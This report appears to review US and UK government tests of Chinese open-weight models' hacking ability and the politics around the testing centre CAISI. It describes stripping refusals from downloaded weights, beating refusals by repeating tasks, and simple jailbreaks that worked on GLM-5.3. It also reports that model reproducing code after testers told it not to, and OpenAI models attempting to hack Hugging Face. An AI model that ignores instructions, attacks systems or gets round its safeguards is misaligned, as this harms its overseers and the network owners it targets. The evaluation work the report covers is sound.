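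The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3 may be weaker at hacking than at other work because of distillation, which is training one model on another's answers. Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so the copied answers would contain little about exploits. This explanation is plausible but untested. It doesn't extend to Chinese models in general, since GLM-5.2 was closer to the American frontier in hacking than overall.

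### Why GLM-5.2 has two scores

GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own assessment and 24% in its joint assessment with UK AISI, published six days later. The Decoder gives the second figure as 24.4%. CAISI and UK AISI did not explain the difference in either assessment.

The most likely explanation is a different way of counting. Lee and Brumley run each model three times on each flaw and credit it with every step it achieves in any of the runs. A model that achieves three, three and five steps averages 3.7, but it gets credit for at least five when the runs are combined. This way of counting would raise GLM-5.2's score from 21.4% to 24.4% if it added about half a step per flaw.

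A change of setup could also be responsible. For its assessment, CAISI rebuilt ExploitBench in different software and set it to prompt models to continue when they stopped early. Lee and Brumley found that such prompts can change results greatly. With them, GPT-5.5 gained control inside V8's barrier on 22 flaws instead of 13, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8.

Chance may account for some of the difference as well. CAISI's margin of 0.9 points for GLM-5.2 is what one would get by treating 16 steps on 41 flaws in three runs as 1,968 independent results:

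√(0.214 × 0.786 / 1,968) ≈ 0.009

But the steps aren't independent. A model that can't trigger a flaw usually misses all the later steps too, so the real margin may be wider.

Some versions of the scoring give a model full marks for a flaw once it runs its own code, but this can't explain the difference between GLM-5.2's scores because GLM-5.2 never got that far. Whatever the cause, it is safer to compare Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 within the joint assessment, where Kimi K3 led by eight points. Comparing Kimi K3's score with GLM-5.2's earlier score of 21.4% would exaggerate the lead.

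### The Last Ones

ExploitBench covers a single piece of software, while a real break-in usually involves many machines. UK AISI's simulation The Last Ones has about 20 machines in four separate parts of a company network. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the goal is to steal data from a protected internal database, and the attack has 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. The attacker has to explore the network, steal login details and move from machine to machine. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

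TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* explains that the later steps take longer and require more specialist knowledge. A model that reaches step 17 may therefore have done much less than half of the work the attack requires.

Kimi K3 had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. It completed all 32 steps once and reached step 17 on average. If that average includes the successful attempt, the other nine averaged about step 15.

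Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate from 0.3% to 45%. The two best American models had succeeded in six and seven of their ten attempts. GPT-5.5 had succeeded in only two in the spring, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, so it may have been no more reliable than Kimi K3.

The Last Ones leaves out much of what makes a real attack difficult. The network has no defenders and no security software to detect or stop an intruder, and models are not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. The designers built in a path to the database, so a route always exists and a model that reaches a dead end has reason to keep looking. The model also starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to obtain.

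Taking these limits into account, CAISI and UK AISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself if someone directs it and gives it initial access. One completed attack is enough to support a claim this narrow.

UK AISI has since built harder simulations, including Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted attack route. In UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, both of OpenAI's Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while its GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The best American models were thus no longer limited to weakly defended networks.

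*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the private security research firm Irregular, supports the finding that Kimi K3 was an advance for open-weight models. Irregular ran its own copy of the model. Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to complete any of the firm's multi-stage attack scenarios, none of which GLM-5.2 had solved. Kimi K3 still had no verified success in Irregular's hardest tests, which require a model to find and exploit flaws in real software.

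### Why the American models ran without filters

In the ability tests, CAISI and UK AISI switched off the closed American models' outer safeguards so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. If a filter had stopped Mythos Preview at the start of every ExploitBench task, Kimi K3 would have looked better at hacking. In CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, every model still had the refusals it had learned in training.

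The 76% average therefore reflects what American developers' models can do without filters, but the public gets versions with the filters on. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the exploits or attacks in the joint assessment, so its 32% is much closer to what a user can get. A criminal might get more help from Kimi K3 than from a stronger American model with a good filter.

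CAISI re-enabled the filters on Opus and GPT-5.5 when it tested GLM-5.2's safeguards. That was the right choice because those tests measured what the public can get a model to do.

### Safeguards that a user can remove

CAISI describes its safeguard results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easily the model can be misused, because a test that relies on prompts can't show that an open-weight model is hard to misuse. Anyone who has the weights can alter them to remove the refusals, for example by a method called abliteration.

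If a model refuses 28 of 30 malicious requests, its measured compliance rate is 7%, but a person who has removed the refusals might get answers to all 30.

Removing safeguards may not be necessary. UK AISI found that V4 Pro occasionally refused its hacking tasks, but the testers got around the refusals by repeating the task a few times.

Resistance to hijacking is more durable than refusals. A hijacked agent harms the person running it, so that person has no reason to remove the protection. GLM-5.2's good results against hijacking should therefore still apply after someone downloads the model, while its refusals stop only people who lack the skill or the wish to remove them.

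A developer could also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. In October 2026, UK AISI reported that this worked well in open-weight protein models, but that further training might undo it. Filtering would probably be harder for hacking, because writing an exploit takes much of the same knowledge as ordinary programming.

At present, a model's size may be a stronger barrier to misuse than its refusals. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. But a criminal group can rent servers. Moonshot's license for the weights requires some companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement, but this won't deter criminals.

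The ability scores may be too low as well. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (Kang, Gwon and Park, 2026) tested two open-weight models on ExploitBench and found that they often stopped with most of their budget unused. One of the models, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, scored 32.4% on 21 of the easier flaws when its run ended as soon as it stopped. It scored 67.0% when software kept it going for up to 2,000 turns and helped it set aside premature conclusions that a step was impossible. GPT-5.5 had scored 58.6% on the same flaws, though with only 300 turns.

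CAISI already urged models to continue when it tested GLM-5.2, so the scores should capture some of this gain. It also stopped the models after 300 messages. A patient attacker could go on for longer, although Kang and colleagues found that progress slowed sharply in long runs.

### GLM-5.3 and later assessments

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks of further safety work because it considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws. The delay gave defenders a little time but couldn't make the safeguards permanent.

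CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking ability on 17 September. CAISI found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far, but about four months behind the leading American systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own assessment of GLM-5.3 on 30 October. The news article *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reported that the model was more than twice as good at writing attack code as its predecessor. UK AISI had said it would run its full tests on Kimi K3 once the weights were public, but its blog listed no such follow-up by late November.

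Private tests of GLM-5.3 gave mixed results. Anthropic found that it produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. In Irregular's tests, it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, while GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test. Irregular also saw GLM-5.3 reproduce code from memory after testers had told it not to. On any benchmark built on known flaws, a model may succeed by reproducing a published exploit instead of working one out.

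The evidence on safeguards was more consistent. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against protected Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Irregular's result is consistent with their finding about GLM-5.3.

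### Is a model that trails the frontier a threat?

Press coverage of Kimi K3 mostly concerned its rank. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) led with the gap between 32.2% and 76.2%. That interpretation is correct and matters to officials deciding on export controls or trying to predict what Chinese models will do next.

The risk to a hospital with unpatched servers depends on whether criminals can use a model that is good enough to break in, even if an American model could do so more reliably. Kimi K3 is sometimes good enough to break into a network as weak as The Last Ones.

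An attacker who can choose among many targets doesn't need a reliable model. If Kimi K3 succeeded in 10% of attempts, someone with initial access to 100 such networks would succeed against about ten of them. UK AISI estimated that one full-length attempt with GLM-5.2 cost about $46, so 100 attempts at a similar price would cost about $4,600.

These figures may overstate the danger. Human criminals already break into weakly defended networks, and the July assessments didn't measure how much Kimi K3 would add to what they can do, or estimate how many real networks resemble the simulation. Some attempts on real networks would also set off alarms, which carry no penalty in The Last Ones.

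Defenders can also use open-weight models. When OpenAI's models tried to hack into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used open-weight models to help stop them, according to The Decoder. A ban on publishing weights would deny such models to defenders as well as attackers.

The American lead reduces the danger only if defenders use it. UK AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare by using the best closed models to find and fix flaws before downloadable models catch up. Fasano and colleagues report that selected defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. But a patch protects only the organizations that install it, and those with weak defenses are often slow to install patches. Nobody can withdraw a downloaded model to give them more time. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee found that Chinese open-weight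 models were already widely used across the American economy, and that much of this use, though lawful, was hard to track.

Chinese models can also become more dangerous while their lag behind American models stays the same. CAISI's tests put both GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 about four months behind the American frontier in hacking, but GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at writing attack code by the Japanese institute's measure.

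## The June 2026 order and the halt in publication

The White House reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reviews of AI models after President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which gave other agencies the lead in testing advanced models for hacking ability. Weeks after that instruction, CAISI published its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. In November, reporters were still describing a halt in publication, but CAISI has published three assessments of Chinese models since the instruction, as many as in the nine months before it.

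### The alarm over Mythos

Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was so good at exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organizations. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give access to 70 more.

Around the end of April, the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, met with technology companies and trade groups to discuss such models. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that the office was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to test AI used by federal, state and local governments.

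The order Trump signed is broader than that plan because it isn't limited to AI that governments use. An earlier draft gave the government 90 days to review a model, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). Trump rejected the draft because he worried it would stifle innovation. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, reportedly dropped his opposition once the review period was shortened to 30 days.

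### What the order provides

Much of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is about defending computer systems. It directs the Treasury, for example, to form a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can coordinate the search for software flaws. For model testing, the order gave the agencies 60 days to set up a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for developers.

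| Job | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Build the classified tests and design the voluntary framework | The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) |
| Advise them | The National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, and the Commerce Department through NIST |
| Decide what counts as a "covered frontier model" | The director of the NSA, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA's director and defense officials |

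A covered frontier model is one whose hacking ability passes a threshold, which the order leaves the agencies to set. The order describes the benchmarking process as classified, and Axios interprets this as covering the threshold too. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", the same phrase the White House's AI Action Plan used about publication. The order doesn't mention sharing the assessments with the public.

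Under the order, the review of up to 30 days comes before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. News reports usually describe it as coming before the model's release. If a developer planned to give a model to selected banks on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, officials could have it from 1 September, two months before the public.

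A developer can refuse testing. The order states that nothing in its section on testing authorizes a mandatory license or permit for releasing a model. The Brennan Center asked what would happen if the 30 days ran out while officials and the developer still disagreed. The order does not address this, so the developer could apparently release the model.

But the government has other powers. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic cut off foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A developer might therefore think it risky to decline a voluntary review.

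The order also provides no new money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the order leaves unclear what resources the benchmarking work will have. The Brennan Center says that CISA had already lost a third of its staff and that the Treasury lacks the expertise to lead the government's work on AI risks.

### What was left for CAISI

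The order doesn't name CAISI. Its parent agency, NIST, may advise on the tests and the framework, but the NSA director doesn't have to consult NIST when designating a model. This is odd, because CAISI had been testing models for hacking ability for well over a year and already had agreements with five American developers.

Trump did not cancel those agreements or the tasks in the AI Action Plan. The order's benchmarking also does not cover biology, chemistry, agent hijacking or political slant, all of which CAISI has tested. In principle, the NSA could judge whether a model is dangerous as a hacking tool while CAISI continued its other work.

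Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarizes Wall Street Journal reporting. About a month later, Transformer described CAISI as sidelined but also mentioned reports that it would play a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards. Both descriptions are hard to check while the framework is secret.

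### The instruction to stop publishing

The Journal first reported the halt on 9 June, citing unnamed sources. Administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while agencies carried out the order. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and to share its findings within the government.

White House spokeswoman Liz Huston neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, telling the Journal only that carrying out the president's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort". The executive order contains no such instruction, and classifying the NSA's tests does not by itself classify CAISI's. No text of the instruction is public, so the scope of the halt can only be inferred from secondhand descriptions and from what CAISI published next.

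### What stopped, and for how long

These are the dates of CAISI's published evaluations of Chinese models:

| Model | Published | Days since the previous evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 30 September 2025 | |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 12 December 2025 | 73 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 May 2026 | 140 |
| GLM-5.2 | 17 July 2026 | 77 |
| Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | 23 July 2026 | 6 |
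| GLM-5.3 | 17 September 2026 | 56 |

The reported halt began during the 77 days between the V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 assessments. That gap was much shorter than the previous one, so nobody could have detected the halt from these dates alone. If the halt covered Chinese models, it either lasted at most about six weeks, from the signing of the order to the GLM-5.2 assessment, or allowed exceptions.

GLM-5.2 is the only published case in which the halt may have caused a delay. CAISI published its results on V4 Pro and Kimi K3 about a week after each model came out, but took a month with GLM-5.2. It completed that assessment on 8 July and released it nine days later. In between, CAISI may have been waiting for White House clearance or doing ordinary editing. The assessment gives Z.ai's stock market value as of 17 July, so someone was still updating the text on the day of publication.

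It is harder to establish which models the halt covered. It may have applied only to American models, which would explain why reports on Chinese ones continued. But CAISI had published almost nothing on American models since 2024, so a halt limited to them would have stopped only reports that CAISI was planning, if there were any.

The halt therefore probably covered Chinese models at first, and officials then lifted it or began to approve reports one by one. The GLM-5.2 assessment is also evidence against a lasting ban on publishing results for American models, because it includes hacking scores for Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, the model that prompted the alarm.

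On 8 November the Associated Press reported, in a story carried by ABC News, that the center "has stopped publishing its research". Taken literally, this was wrong, because CAISI had published three assessments of Chinese models since June, the latest 52 days earlier. On 24 November NIST also released the center's draft guide to measuring uplift, which gives advice on methods but does not assess any model. The AP's statement is more accurate for American models, because CAISI has not published a separate assessment of one since the order.

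The AP also wrote that Congress started asking about the missing reports in August, but a senator had already asked in June. The dates don't show how many assessments CAISI finished but never released. All three assessments released after the order found that the Chinese model trailed the American frontier. Independent testers broadly agreed, so this isn't evidence that officials picked flattering results. It is still unclear whether CAISI could publish a result unflattering to American models.

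### The framework of August 2026

The agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft, and a White House official said the agencies then met the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The official added that the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" a document to everyone just because it was unclassified.

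The next day, White House staff went over the framework with a larger group of companies. Forlini reported that Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended. By this account, they reviewed a "current draft", and it was unclear whether the text was final.

The order gives the best outline of what the framework should contain. The framework should explain how a developer finds out whether its model is covered. It should set terms for the government's access, including confidentiality, protection against leaks by insiders, and intellectual property. It should also give developers and officials a way to choose the trusted partners that get early access. It was unclear in August whether those partners could include foreign governments, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

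It is unclear whether the framework covers open-weight models. Axios' sources said that the August meetings discussed open-source models, but Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes the framework as a review of certain models whose code is not public. If that description is right, the framework excludes the releases for which early review matters most, because a developer can't recall an open-weight model. A voluntary American process would in any case do little about Chinese models, because the government can't test them until it gets access, usually when everyone else does.

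Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) names the Commerce Department's export control bureau, the Treasury and two White House offices as defendants, but not NIST. Two weeks later the government released 132 pages. Screenshots in Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) show that almost everything in them was blacked out, but the pages did reveal that Kratsios and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

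The two sides reached an agreement in September. But around the end of October, Cairncross's office declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

It is not publicly known whether any model has gone through the framework. In August, the administration gave no starting date for it. Forlini lists reviews of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber, but these reviews all took place before the framework was finished.

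There is one indirect sign that officials have used the order's framework. In September, the White House wanted to review new models before Britain's AI Security Institute did, and the order likewise gives the American government access to a model before other trusted partners. The White House later withdrew a related request, so even if officials were following the framework, they may have dropped that part of it.

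### Would the reports help an attacker?

The White House gave no reason for the halt when it became public. Gizmodo reported that the instruction came amid concern that criminals could use models like Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The obvious argument for secrecy is that criminals might learn from a report on a model's capabilities which model to use and how.

CAISI's 21-page assessment of GLM-5.2 contains little that would help someone misuse the model. It includes no working exploit and no biology questions, and it doesn't identify the public jailbreaks that worked best. The most useful hint is that GLM-5.2 will write exploits if the request states no criminal purpose, and anyone could discover that by using the model for an afternoon.

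The Kimi K3 assessment is more sensitive because it reveals that the model can break into a small, weakly defended network. Even so, secrecy would probably have hurt defenders more than attackers. A criminal group can try Kimi K3 on real targets, but the manager of a small hospital's network is unlikely to test it and has to hear about the danger from someone else.

Secrecy makes more sense for a flaw that a developer can still fix. If CAISI had published the 2025 ChatGPT Agent flaws immediately, it would have put OpenAI's customers at risk, but there was much less reason to hide the flaws once OpenAI had fixed them. This argument supports briefly delaying publication for closed products, but not withholding results on open-weight models, because developers can't repair copies that people have already downloaded.

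### Sources, methods and thresholds

Another worry is that publishing results could reveal how the government tests models or what it knows. This is a real danger when tests use classified questions about nuclear weapons.

CAISI's published work on Chinese models mostly avoids this problem. Eight of the nine capability benchmarks in the GLM-5.2 assessment are public. CAISI described the tasks in the ninth benchmark, and in its private tests of hijacking and safeguards, only in general terms. It downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, where the model is publicly available, so no intelligence source was at risk.

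The NSA's threshold gives officials a better reason for caution. Suppose CAISI published hacking scores of 1,000 for one model and 1,100 for another, and it became known that the NSA had designated only the second as a covered frontier model. Outsiders could then guess that the threshold roughly matched a score between 1,000 and 1,100. A developer that wanted to avoid review could aim just below it.

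The guess would be rough, because the NSA has its own tests. It would also depend on a leak about which models the NSA had designated. Officials could reduce the risk by publishing results only for Chinese models, or by waiting a few months.

None of this explains why the framework itself is secret. Its rules on confidentiality agreements and intellectual property would not help a hacker. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Forlini, called the decision to withhold the framework "baffling". Parts of it might refer to the classified threshold, but officials could redact those and release the rest.

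### Would companies stop cooperating?

Testing is voluntary, so a company that expects CAISI to publish embarrassing results might stop sharing its models. This is the most serious argument for secrecy, because without access CAISI would have little to publish about unreleased models.

The GLM-5.2 assessment is a partial test of this argument. CAISI ran versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 that lacked their outer safeguards and weren't available to the public, and it published the scores under each model's name. Readers could see that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was better at writing exploits and that GPT-5.5, from its direct competitor OpenAI, solved more hacking puzzles. The week before news of the halt broke, OpenAI had called for CAISI to be strengthened, so it can't have been very afraid of the center.

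But these scores were flattering to the American companies, whose models beat a Chinese rival at hacking. A company would have more reason to object to a report that its filters had failed. In the Kimi K3 assessment, UK AISI and CAISI gave several of the American results as averages, without naming the models in the text. This avoids singling out individual companies, but a customer can't use an average to choose between them.

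### The case for publishing

Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June. He supported the NSA's involvement and asked that CAISI be allowed to keep working alongside the agency and, "to the extent possible", to publish its research. His office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) made the request sound firmer than it was.

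Budd argued that open findings help later researchers and strengthen the field of AI testing. He also wrote that CAISI's work on DeepSeek helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese platforms. He read the order as letting the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The order's text is less clear, because the director's decision seems to concern which models are covered. The GLM-5.2 assessment came out three weeks after the letter, but no public evidence links it to Budd's request.

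CAISI's assessments support his point about research fairly well. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI stated which model version and settings it used and reported reproducing two of Z.ai's own results. It also disclosed that mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without a special prompt from Z.ai. Another laboratory that didn't know about the prompt might have concluded that CAISI's scores were wrong. The Kimi K3 assessment refers readers to earlier reports for details of its scoring method, so each report makes the next one easier to understand.

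Taylor (2026) went further than Budd in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, arguing that safety benchmarks themselves should be public and easy to interpret. Jake Taylor helped establish the center at NIST and now runs an AI company. But if all benchmarks were public, developers could train their models on PortBench, the private test that gave CAISI its main evidence against Z.ai's claim about GLM-5.2's coding ability.

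CAISI's answer to Z.ai shows how a published report can check a company's claims. CAISI's reports also cover subjects that companies leave out. Z.ai had reported no results for hacking, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. A business that wanted to run GLM-5.2 as an email agent could learn from CAISI that the model resisted hijacking better than other Chinese open-weight models. That finding is more useful than Budd's general warning about unsafe platforms, and it favors a Chinese product.

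The July assessments give defenders less practical help, because they don't list flaws to fix or recommend precautions. A security team can mainly use them to judge how urgent its work is. For example, the finding that a downloadable model could complete the attack on a simulated network is a reason to install patches this month instead of next year.

The case for publishing is strongest for American models, because far fewer outsiders can test them without their safeguards. When Anthropic or OpenAI says that a new model's safeguards are adequate, CAISI may already know whether that is true. The Congressional Research Service noted that the older agreements with those two companies did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Lifting the halt would therefore do little to help the public check American companies' claims. CAISI would have to publish more than it did before June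 2026, and the companies would have to keep volunteering for tests.

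## CAISI's leadership, budget and independence

CAISI has shown it can test a new Chinese model in about a week, but the rest of its mandate is harder to meet. The center has had no permanent director since July 2026 and gets about $10 million a year from Congress. The White House has reportedly begun to supervise its senior staff.

### Three leaders in four months

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became head of CAISI in April 2026. The White House removed Burns four days later. According to Transformer, the reasons reportedly included the administration's dislike of Anthropic.

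Chris Fall took over as CAISI's director and resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head. In an August letter to Lutnick, Khanna first called Fall's departure a resignation, then cited reports that the White House "abruptly ousted" both Burns and Fall. Bennet and ABC News report only that Fall resigned.

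In August, a nomination for a permanent director was reportedly several weeks away. Raman was still acting director in November, and no appointment had been announced by early December. Raman also runs the rest of NIST, and CAISI accounts for only about half a percent of NIST's $1.85 billion budget.

CAISI has continued its technical work despite the vacancy. Under Raman, it has published its assessments of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 and its draft guide to measuring uplift. The vacancy has probably hurt the center's influence more. An acting director with another full-time job has less time to argue for CAISI's findings in Washington, and any successor will know how quickly Burns lost the post.

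### What $10 million buys

For fiscal 2026, Congress set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI work, including up to $10 million for CAISI, according to a budget statement quoted by Federal Budget IQ. Transformer puts the center's funding for the year at about $15 million, because it also counts half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund.

ABC News reports that the UK AI Security Institute has about eight times CAISI's budget, while Transformer says almost six times. ABC's figure is based on a CAISI budget of $10 million and Transformer's on $15 million, so both put the UK institute's budget at roughly $80 million to $90 million.

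Neither outlet says how many people work at CAISI. Transformer says the British institute has more than three times as many staff, which would give it up to twice as much money per employee. ABC News reports that people have left CAISI but doesn't say how many. Those who remain include Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. Transformer says the center is widely thought to have some of the best technical talent in Washington.

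Tests are often cheap to run, as the $46 hacking attempts with GLM-5.2 show. Studies with human participants cost much more. If an uplift trial with 2,000 people cost $1,000 per person, it would use a fifth of CAISI's annual appropriation.

The center also has to choose which developers to cover. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), lists seven leading Chinese developers. CAISI has published evaluations of models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, but not from the other four, Alibaba, Baidu, MiniMax and Tencent. With its present budget, CAISI can examine a few important Chinese models a year, but it can't follow the whole Chinese industry or do the work the AI Action Plan calls for of finding out where American companies use Chinese models.

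CAISI's budget for fiscal 2027 is also unsettled. The fiscal year began on 1 October 2026, but on 12 November the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) still had only a draft of the bill that funds the Commerce Department.

### A desk at the White House

On 12 October Reuters, citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. The three, whose names are not public, would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official said the move was needed because of problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

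A Commerce official gave The Information an earlier date, saying Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center about six months before. If so, Cairncross was already helping to manage CAISI in June, when he and other officials told it to pause its public reports.

ABC News carried a similar account from the Associated Press on 8 November. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story doesn't name the office, so this may be the arrangement The Information described. An informal arrangement is hard for outsiders to examine because there may be no document showing who can give CAISI orders.

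The White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISI. Instead, it said Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force, had asked his science and technology advisers for a report on risks, and would ensure continued American leadership. According to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), Clayton leads the new force, which will consult consumers, religious groups and AI companies, among others. It is unclear whether Clayton has any authority over CAISI.

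Critics worry that the White House could change or suppress findings to please the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make these decisions. Others expect that being closer to the president will give the center more influence and perhaps more money.

Some evidence supports the case for more influence. Fall was reportedly briefed on what Anthropic's Mythos and Fable could do, but CAISI seems to have had little influence on the decision to restrict them. CAISI officials based at the White House might have had more say. The British institute also has close links to its government and still publishes regularly. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. There is no sign yet of the extra money.

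Critics may overstate how independent CAISI was before the move. Lutnick is a political appointee too, and he used the DeepSeek evaluation to declare that American AI dominates. The greater danger is that White House officials will decide what a report says before NIST's scientists have reviewed it. CAISI has published no evaluation of a Chinese model since the move became public, but it once went 140 days between evaluations, so the gap doesn't yet mean much.

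### Independence for an office that takes sides

CAISI is part of the government, so it can't be independent of it. Elected officials can reasonably tell it to study Chinese models before French ones, and they decide what to do about the results. But CAISI needs the freedom to choose its methods, report the scores it gets and publish them without first asking whether officials will welcome them.

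CAISI's job of promoting American AI gives it a reason to make Chinese models look weak. But an office that wants a larger budget also has a reason to make them look dangerous, so its evaluations could be biased in either direction.

A proposal in Remler's report could reduce the problem, although Remler's concern is policy, not bias. Remler argues that the government should measure what Chinese systems can do instead of how far they trail American ones, because rankings encourage complacency when the American lead grows and defeatism when it shrinks. Whether Kimi K3 can break into a simulated network doesn't depend on how well American models perform, so an office that promotes American AI has less to gain from skewing that result than from skewing a ranking.

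There are at least four ways in which political pressure could distort CAISI's work:

| Risk | Example | Published safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tests | Staff pick benchmarks on which Chinese models are known to do badly | CAISI says it chose its benchmarks for V4 Pro in advance, but it published no dated plan |
| Framing | A summary leaves out the subjects in which a Chinese model did well | CAISI publishes detailed scores, so readers can check the summary |
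| Timing | An official holds a report until a trade negotiation is over | None in the AI Action Plan, which sets no deadline |
| Suppression | An official withholds a report altogether | None in the AI Action Plan, which asks for publication only "as appropriate" |

The timing and suppression of reports are the risks that most need a firm rule, because outsiders can rerun public benchmarks but can't check a report they don't know exists.

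Other agencies have such rules. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes unemployment figures on pre-announced dates. Trump still fired the bureau's head in August 2025 after a weak jobs report, but the schedule makes it hard for an official to withhold a bad number unnoticed.

Joint testing also offers some protection. Officials in Washington would have struggled to suppress the Kimi K3 results because UK AISI had them too. CAISI has published only one joint assessment of a Chinese model.

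### A bill to put the center into law

CAISI still has no basis in law. The U.S. House's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) has come closest of any bill to changing this. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 18 June with support from both parties, and the House science committee approved it unanimously a week later. The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker entry, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), lists no action since then. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

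The committee considered a revised text, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026). It would keep the center inside NIST and continue voluntary testing, without any power to regulate. It would also address several of CAISI's weaknesses, mostly in part:

- **Leadership.** The commerce secretary would have three months to appoint a director. This deadline covers only the first appointment, and the director would have no fixed term or protection from being fired, so the White House could still remove someone after four days.
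- **Influence.** The director would take part in any White House process on AI policy and could send findings straight to the National Security Council.
- **Publication.** The director "may" publish evaluations. This would settle who decides, which the AI Action Plan leaves open, but a director whom the White House can fire is unlikely to defy it often.
- **Review.** Publications would go through NIST's internal review for its laboratories, but only as far as the director finds this practicable and appropriate.
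- **Reports to Congress.** Each year the commerce secretary would have to send two committees a comparison of American and adversaries' AI. Lawmakers would then get some findings even if the center stopped publishing.

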